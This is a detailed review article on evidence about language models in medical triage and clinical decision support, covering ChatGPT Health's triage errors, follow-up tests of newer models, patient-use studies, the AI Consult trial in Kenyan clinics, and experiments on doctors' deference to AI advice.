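ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency messages, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged 83 of the 128 cases that needed only home care, mostly by one level, but did not recommend an emergency department for any of them.

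The 64 emergency messages describe only two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using his inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* breaks the errors down:

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
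|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 too low | 15 of 16 too low |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 too low | 0 of 16 too low |

Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The team also tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in response to all 128 of those messages. Including those cases in the main result would have made the under-triage rate 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the service misses real emergencies, because the researchers did not choose their cases to match the mix that users bring. The results suggest that it recognizes textbook emergencies but can miss one that is still developing.

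The explanations that came with the wrong answers suggest how this happens. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanation mentioned slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but then emphasized that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetic case, it described normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, although the patient already met the criteria for an emergency. All five diabetic errors came from the version with test results. Five in 16 is a small count, and a model's explanation may not show what produced its answer. Still, accurate but irrelevant reassuring details probably lowered the rating.

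Test results made ChatGPT Health's advice on minor illness more accurate. For a sore throat with a mild fever, it recommended more care than necessary in 13 of 16 messages that listed only symptoms, and in none that included a negative strep test. People at home rarely have that result, so the over-triage rate for symptoms alone, which was 95% across all the home-care cases, is closer to what ordinary users would see. Sending someone with a sore throat to a doctor is also a more forgivable error when nobody has tested for strep.

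An irrelevant detail had its most extreme effect on the banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. A 27-year-old patient wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 conversations when the message contained only this history. When the message also listed normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger he was in, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

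### What a friend's reassurance changed

Some messages included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in edge cases, the rating changed in 32 of 240 messages with such a remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%), a fourfold difference. The reported odds ratio is larger, at 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), because it compares versions of the same case, and the rating never changed in some cases. It does not mean that a change was almost twelve times as likely.

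The data do not show that a relative's reassurance makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (15 of 112) than without one (20 of 112), a difference that could be chance. Of the 40 changed ratings in edge cases, 21 moved toward less urgent care and 19 toward more. Some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance, so changes in both directions are unsurprising. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted.

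The remaining effect is real but limited, as the arithmetic with d would predict. A remark can change a close decision. This matters more because ChatGPT Health already tended to choose the lower rating in close decisions. When the physicians accepted either C or D, it chose C 72.7% of the time.

### OpenAI's reply and the retests

OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, and that it updates the model continuously. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that in real conversations, follow-up questions from the user or the chatbot can change the assessment of risk. The test did not allow follow-up questions. Each message included instructions to use only the information provided and to choose one letter, even if the model would normally ask a question first.

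The researchers replied that their patients wrote unusually clear and complete messages, so real users would probably get worse advice. That is plausible for a single message, but it may not hold when a chatbot can ask for missing information.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of OpenAI's objection. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave the 60 original descriptions to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic variant of each description (a white man, no remark, no obstacle). They varied whether the message kept its original layout or read like a patient's own writing, and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could reply freely. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also converted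 the free replies, including their own, into letters.

| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but under-triage of emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. All the free-text replies that were rated too low were rated C. For the diabetic patient without test results, a typical reply said that this looked like ketoacidosis, that he should check his glucose and ketones immediately and see someone today, and that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't test. The models that converted replies into ratings had been told to rate the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so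 they rated this reply C.

That reply is hard to call a failure, because a patient who owns a meter and follows the instructions will reach the hospital. But a patient who reads "see someone today" and phones for an appointment may not, and the letter C reflects that risk. Some of the change may come from scoring and some from advice that really was less urgent. The experiment can't separate the two, because the models wrote a new answer in each format.

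The retest does not show that newer models are safer than ChatGPT Health either. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four basic descriptions, or 25%, but four cases are too few to distinguish that rate from the six models' 17%. All of the six models' errors with the original prompt came from the asthma patient without test results. When his test results were included, they sent him to the emergency department every time, whereas ChatGPT Health had told him to wait.

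A physician who helped with the retest also doubted that this asthma patient needed an emergency department, since the patient could speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues' rating has more support, from three physicians and published asthma guidelines. The doubt is more reasonable for the version without test results, because the researchers removed the carbon dioxide reading that signaled danger but kept the rating of D.

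In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the answer format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could reply freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 runs when choosing a letter and in all 25 when replying freely, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A hospital or regulator that reads a single under-triage rate should therefore ask how the testers worded the cases and collected the answers.

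### Whether the models ask

OpenAI's defense depends on the chatbot asking the right question before it gives advice. Hua and colleagues built CARE-Bench to test whether chatbots do this. They took real and simulated medical conversations and rewrote each as up to three successive messages from a patient. A model replied after each message, and GPT-5.5 classified the reply as one of four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent visit, or recommend urgent care.

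The researchers tested 11 models on 269 such points. Their main measure was the F1 score, calculated for each of the four actions and then averaged, with 100 as a perfect score. Given only the patient's words, the models scored between 31 and 50. When the researchers added a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, 10 of the 11 improved, and scores ranged from 47 to 63. Even with the instruction, only 33.5% of replies asked for more information when that was the right action, and most of the others recommended care too early.

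Their example of a poor reply comes from ChatGPT-5.5. A user writes only that she feels dizzy and asks what to do. The reply begins with advice to lie down and sip water, followed by more than a dozen signs that she should call an ambulance, an explanation of common causes, and finally four questions for her. All of this is sound medicine, but the questions matter most, and a dizzy person may stop reading before she reaches them.

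Some of the low scores reflect the scoring method. A reply that both recommends a visit and asks a question has to go into one category, and people can disagree about which one. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases, and the human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee, not experienced triage nurses. But the shortfall is too large for these problems to explain all of it. CARE-Bench weakens OpenAI's defense, because a longer conversation helps only if the chatbot asks questions and the patient answers them.

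A chatbot's stated confidence cannot replace a follow-up question to the patient. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked for a confidence rating with each answer, and 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were "high", including those in all 23 cases where a chatbot under-triaged an emergency.

### Social labels, typing errors and tone

Details about who the patient is can also change the advice. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models the same emergency cases with different labels for race, income, housing and sexuality. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the patient was labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They suggested advanced scans more often when the patient was labelled high-income.

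Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex on ChatGPT Health's triage advice. Among clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the chatbot under-triaged 17.0% of messages from Black patients and 14.3% of those from white patients, but the data are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. The messages either described the patient as Black or gave no race. This is realistic, since few people mention being white when describing symptoms, but it means the study didn't test messages that described the patient as white.

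In the retest, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two of the newer models the asthma and diabetes cases without test results, using all 16 variants of each case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7 of 16 asthma messages and 9 of 16 diabetes messages, and was less consistent when the message included a friend's remark. These results don't establish a racial bias, because the same model can answer the same message differently on different days. To isolate the effect of a label, a tester would have to send each version many times and compare how often the model recommends emergency care.

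Advice that differs by sex isn't always wrong, since abdominal pain can mean something different in a woman who might be pregnant. Typing errors make a cleaner test because they carry no information about the illness. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, became more likely to advise patients to manage their symptoms at home. If current models behave the same way, people who type badly because they are in pain, are in a hurry or don't know the language well could get less urgent advice than others with the same symptoms.

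### Reading a clinician's record

The most favorable recent result for language models in emergency care comes from a different kind of input, electronic medical records. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, on the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers presented each case as it appeared in the electronic record, according to Fortune (2026). At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the right diagnosis in 67.1% of cases.

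Two internal medicine doctors worked from the same text. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), covered 79 patients and shows how the three compared as information accumulated:

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
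| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

A list of up to five diagnoses counted as right if it included the correct one or something very close. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them, and could rarely guess. At triage, o1 was right for 52 of the 79 patients, and the two doctors it was compared with were right for 43 and 38. This is an impressive result from notes that nobody had prepared for a test, though there were few patients.

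The o1 result is weak evidence of how well the model would advise someone at home. Before o1 read anything, a nurse had questioned the patient, measured vital signs and decided which details to write down. The triage data included the nurse's provisional diagnosis and an urgency score, so o1 did not have to judge urgency, which is the main thing a patient needs from triage advice. Software that supports clinicians during visits, such as AI Consult in Kenya, also benefits from having a professional take the history.

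The patients also differed from those who consult a chatbot. Doctors had admitted all of them to a medical ward or intensive care, so the sample included nobody with a harmless sore throat, and a system that treated everyone as seriously ill would not have lost points. The two doctors had to work without seeing the patient, which kept them from doing much of what they do well. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, makes a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, where he says the task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Brodeur and colleagues had noted in the earlier version that emergency decisions often center on triage and immediate treatment rather than on an accurate diagnosis.

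### When members of the public use the model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) at Oxford measured how much results change when an ordinary person relays a medical case to a chatbot. In their randomized study, 1,298 participants worked through medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or without any of them. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when Bean's team gave them the scenarios directly, while participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% and did no better than the control group.

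A model can be right 95% of the time and still leave most users with the wrong answer, because users may omit important symptoms or fail to pick the right condition from those the model names. Suppose 60% of users mention the decisive symptom. The model names the right condition in 95% of those conversations, along with several others, and 60% of the users who see the right one pick it. Then 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 34%, end up with the correct answer. These percentages are invented to match the total, but participants in the study did leave out details that mattered, and models often mentioned the correct condition when participants did not include it in their final answers.

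In the invented example, a perfect model would raise the result only from 34% to 36%. If the chatbot asked questions that brought out the decisive symptom in 90% of conversations, the result would be 51%. If it also stated its advice clearly enough that 90% of users followed it, the result would reach 77%. Better medical knowledge would therefore help much less than better questions and clearer advice.

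The three models in the Oxford study are now old, and current ones may well do better with the same participants. The newer tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues cannot confirm this, because neither had people use the models. The Oxford participants also worked from written scenarios instead of their own illnesses. They could reread the scenario, but they had not felt the pain it described and may not have known how to answer a question that the text didn't cover.

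Studies with real patients have so far tended to leave out the dangerous cases. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a trial in which AMIE, a conversational system from Google, took the histories of 100 urgent-care patients before their appointments. Clinic staff had already established that none of them needed emergency care, and a physician supervised every conversation. These precautions were sensible, but they meant the trial could not test whether AMIE would recognize an emergency.

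Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it gives a rating. These tests would be cheap and repeatable, and they would address OpenAI's objection. But the Oxford study suggests that real people often answer less clearly than scripted patients. A silent trial could use real patients instead. Patients in an emergency department would describe their symptoms to a chatbot after a nurse had assessed them. Nobody would act on the chatbot's advice, and researchers would later compare it with what the patients turned out to need. The trial would still miss people who stayed at home because a chatbot had already told them they could.

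## AI Consult in Kenya: a randomized trial that measured patient outcomes

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult for its clinical officers, who train for about three years and see patients on their own. The tool works from the notes of a clinician who has questioned and examined the patient, unlike a chatbot for the public. It has since been tested in one of the first randomized trials to compare patients' outcomes with and without a language model checking their care.

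### How the tool checks a visit

Penda's first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, from January 2025, which runs automatically. Each time an officer fills in a field of the electronic record, such as the history, diagnosis or medications, and moves to the next, the software sends OpenAI's GPT-4o what she has entered so far, without the patient's name. The prompt also includes a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

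Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her plan unchanged.

Penda first ran the check when an officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Early versions also raised so many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed that standard, but it kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

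### What the notes leave out

In one published example, an officer diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old but didn't mention the anemia shown in the child's blood count. The tool flagged the omission with a red alert, and the officer added iron deficiency anemia to the diagnosis. The tool could catch the omission because the laboratory result was already in the record.

AI Consult cannot examine patients, so it depends on what clinic staff record. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought the baby had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without a recorded heart rate, the tool would have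 had no reason to suggest the check.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 rollout. In three of them, the tool could not have helped because the officer never entered the necessary details or the patient left early. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the advice came too late. Complete notes did not guarantee good advice either. One officer complained of red alerts about injections even though the officer had written that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

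### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits handled by 106 officers. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff co-wrote the paper.

To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. For example, an antibiotic with no documented reason earned a 1 for treatment. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the published reductions for March and April.

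| | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The reduction for tests was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, but the other three were.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When two of them read the same visit, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since they didn't know who had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden a difference between the groups than to have created one.

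More seriously, they judged the notes without seeing the visit. By the end of the study, notes written with the tool had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. An officer who had always asked about fever but only now began writing down the answer would score better without changing her care. This could explain much of the improvement in history-taking. It explains less of the improvement in treatment, because the record shows the prescription either way, but a fuller note can still make the same prescription look better justified.

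When GPT-4.1 graded the visits instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may give better grades to notes that officers have revised to address another language model's feedback.

The 13% reduction in treatment errors also depended on a campaign to get officers to use the advice. In the first month, the estimated reduction was only 4%, and the data were compatible with no reduction. Officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as colleagues whose software generated alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed coaches at each clinic and told officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

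In a follow-up call about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond to the call, so even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, chose patient outcomes as their main measure. Between April and July 2025 they randomized 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but took no part in the design or analysis.

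The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost contact with about 1% of them. Two of six Kenyan family doctors on a panel then reviewed each reported event, also without knowing whether the patient's officer had the tool.

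Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have reduced the odds of failure by as much as 45% or raised them by as much as 8%. Michigan Public describes the adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

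### How the adjusted ratio can fall below 1

The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, so adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of those in the other group, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the other. In the 2025 rollout, Penda had split the officers within each clinic, but the trial apparently did not balance the groups this way.

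In an invented example with two clinics, clinic X has sicker patients than the other, and the tool prevents a fifth of the failures at both.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because half of the patients in the tool group attended Clinic X, compared with a quarter of the other patients. An adjusted analysis shows the benefit because it is based on comparisons between patients at the same clinic.

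Agweyu and colleagues don't publish failure rates by clinic, so nobody outside the team can confirm that this happened. Differences between officers may also have contributed, since a few busy officers with many failures can raise a group's raw rate. The adjusted figure is still the better estimate because it removes differences unrelated to the tool.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI Consult. This is weaker support than it sounds, because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the 14 results are far from independent.

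### Better notes and neglected alerts

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 74% greater for the diagnosis, 71% greater for the treatment plan and 68% greater for completeness. These are clear differences, but officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been grading GPT-4o's wording.

The trial found no such improvement in the decisions it checked. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Officers with the tool identified fewer people as at risk of diabetes (50%, compared with 54% without it), which Agweyu and colleagues suggest may be because the tool had already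 identified some of them as diabetic. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements. Still, there is considerably stronger evidence that the tool improved notes than that it improved treatment.

The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (91.8%) and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases (71.6%), the panel considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified.

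Even if the panel objected to all 195 cases of full adherence, it also objected to at least 521 of the other 805 decisions. The main problem with red alerts was therefore under-reliance, rather than the over-reliance examined in laboratory studies. The panel may have judged some cases too harshly, since an officer could have had a reason she didn't type, such as a family that could not afford a test. Safe advice can also be of little use. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong.

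A review of red alerts cannot show what the tool missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Errors were more common after a red check, but an officer who took green as proof that her plan was sound would often have been wrong.

### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer failures

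About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough or diarrhea recover even if the officer makes a mistake. According to the 2025 study, the tool prevented treatment errors in about 72 of every 1,000 visits. If one such error in 50 led to a failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent only one or two failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would mean that about one in 14 of the prevented errors would have caused a failure.

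Some benefits would also appear too late to be measured, or in people other than the patient treated. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and withholding an unnecessary antibiotic slows the spread of resistant bacteria. An outcome based partly on return visits can also make poor care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expected a drug and didn't get one may have looked for it elsewhere.

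Process measures such as correct diagnoses change sooner than patient outcomes, and trials need fewer patients to detect the change. They are good evidence of benefit when other research has already shown that the process helps patients, as it has for treating high blood pressure. Higher scores for clinical notes have no such established link to better health.

### How large a trial would settle it

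The planners of the trial assumed that the tool would halve treatment failures, from 20 to 10 per 1,000 patients. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × D × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. D allows for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, and the planners set it at 1.5. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance. With the planners' allowance for losing 10% of patients, the totals for both groups are roughly these:

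| Failures per 1,000, without and with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 7,700 |
| 20 and 15 | 36,000 |
| 20 and 18 | 244,000 |

A trial of 9,000 to 10,000 patients could therefore detect a very large benefit but would probably miss one of the size it estimated. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people. The paper gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death.

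Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year would supply enough patients, but it has too few clinicians. At about 90 patients per officer, as in the trial, even the 36,000-patient version would need 400 officers, and Penda employs little more than 100. If each officer saw more patients, D would rise and the extra patients would add less information. A conclusive trial would therefore have to include many clinic networks.

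Longer follow-up would help measure effects on blood pressure and diabetes. The next trial should also recruit officers who have never used AI Consult. The current trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool shortly before. In the earlier study, the share of visits whose first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If officers in the comparison group kept those habits, the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit.

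### Other clinics and newer models

Penda was unusually well prepared, because an earlier rule-based system and other quality work had already raised its adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. That left less for AI Consult to improve. Clinics with weaker care might gain more, as Agweyu and colleagues suggest, but many of them lack the fast connections and coaching that the tool relied on, or the electronic records it cannot run without.

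The trial enrolled few patients at high risk. Only 1.5% were over 55, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency care. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were hospitalized, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.30 to 1.94. The paper's abstract calls the assistance safe. It is reassuring that the panel attributed no serious event to the tool, but the interval does not rule out a near doubling of the odds of death or hospitalization.

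GPT-4o is now an old model. Penda chose it partly because it answered quickly, and the design lets the clinics replace it. A stronger model might catch more of the errors that received a green light. It would help less with symptoms that nobody recorded, or with the advice that officers ignored, most of which was already sound. A more sensitive model could also raise more alerts and make officers less willing to read them. Penda would have to recheck its alert thresholds after any change of model, and the trial's safety results would not automatically apply to the new one.

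### A rule-based tool in Rwanda

ePOCT+, a narrower system, has produced a much larger change in treatment. It is a set of rules on a tablet that guides nurses through a sick child's history, examination and tests. It prompts the nurse for each fact it requires, whereas AI Consult responds only after an officer types. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of ePOCT+ in 32 Rwandan health centers, half of which provided usual care for the first five months.

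Nurses prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.5% without it, counting only consultations they completed in the application. When the researchers assumed that every child with an incomplete record had received antibiotics, the rates were 43.3% and 80.0%, still a very large difference. Because antibiotic prescribing was so common, a change in it was far easier to measure than a change in rare failures was in the Kenyan trial. The difference can't be attributed to the software alone, because the centers with ePOCT+ also received extra blood tests, oxygen monitors and mentoring.

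About 14% of children with ePOCT+ and 13% without it had not recovered or improved after a week, or had gone into the hospital without a referral. The difference was within the limit the researchers had set in advance. However, hospitalizations were about twice as common with ePOCT+. The researchers had assigned centers by geography, not at random, and they suspect that patients at the ePOCT+ centers were already sicker. They note that hospitalizations did not differ significantly when the comparison centers later adopted the system. But the estimate for hospitalizations from the second day onward was still 66% higher after the switch, with an interval from 3% lower to 182% higher, so that comparison doesn't exclude harm.

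A randomized trial in Tanzania gives better evidence of safety. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 health facilities that used ePOCT+ with 20 that provided usual care. Antibiotic prescription rates were 23.2% with ePOCT+ and 70.1% with usual care. Children recovered about equally well in both groups, and the groups did not differ in deaths or in hospitalizations without a referral.

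## Experiments in which doctors received wrong advice from AI

Clinical officers in Kenya left much of AI Consult's sound advice unused. A more familiar worry is that clinicians will accept wrong advice. Having a doctor make the final decision, the usual reassurance, protects patients only if doctors can tell bad advice from good. Researchers have tested whether they can, often by planting errors in the advice.

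### Following wrong advice and ignoring correct advice

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, first appeared in aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of this bias in medicine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

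These gaps overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice. Without any advice, the radiologists would have misread some of the same images. A pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, avoided this problem by comparing general practitioners' answers about skin lesions before and after they saw invented AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct management plans by 29. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

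Clinicians also accept wrong computer advice outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the error in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

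The opposite error, giving correct advice too little weight, is called automation neglect. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUROC than 78% of them, but access to its output did not improve their performance on average. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* describes another experiment, in which doctors disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis 359 times. They ended up wrong in 170 of those cases when they saw only the diagnosis, and in 160 when they also saw an explanation.

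Researchers measure both errors in cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the software's. They count how often doctors switched when the software was right and the doctor was wrong, and how often doctors kept their answer when the reverse was true. A doctor who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, one who ignores all advice scores the opposite, and one who judges the advice perfectly scores 100% on both.

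### Citations that supported wrong answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these two measures to test CORA. This system searches guidelines and textbooks for relevant passages, passes them to a language model and displays the model's answer with the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

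The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched answers in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where they were right and CORA was wrong.

The published counts also show that the physicians were a poor check on CORA's errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had the right answer in 48 of those cases (about half) before they saw CORA's answer, but in only 31 (about a third) afterwards. They also rejected too much of its correct advice. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have scored 87.5%, rather than the 82.6% they achieved by using their judgment.

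Their behavior depended heavily on the citations.

| First answers | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Giving weight to the passages was reasonable, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found a supporting passage, compared with 65.8% on the others. But a passage can be genuine and relevant without establishing the answer. For example, if asked how to treat acne in a pregnant woman, the system might recommend doxycycline and cite a guideline that recommends it for acne. The passage covers the right disease and the right drug but not pregnancy, when doctors normally avoid that drug.

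The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The researchers also did not vary the citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously, so the rating may partly be a result of her change of mind instead of its cause. No physician saw CORA's answers without citations or reconsidered a question without CORA, so the study does not show how much of the 12-point gain came from the citations or from reconsidering the question.

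### Whether explanations expose bad advice

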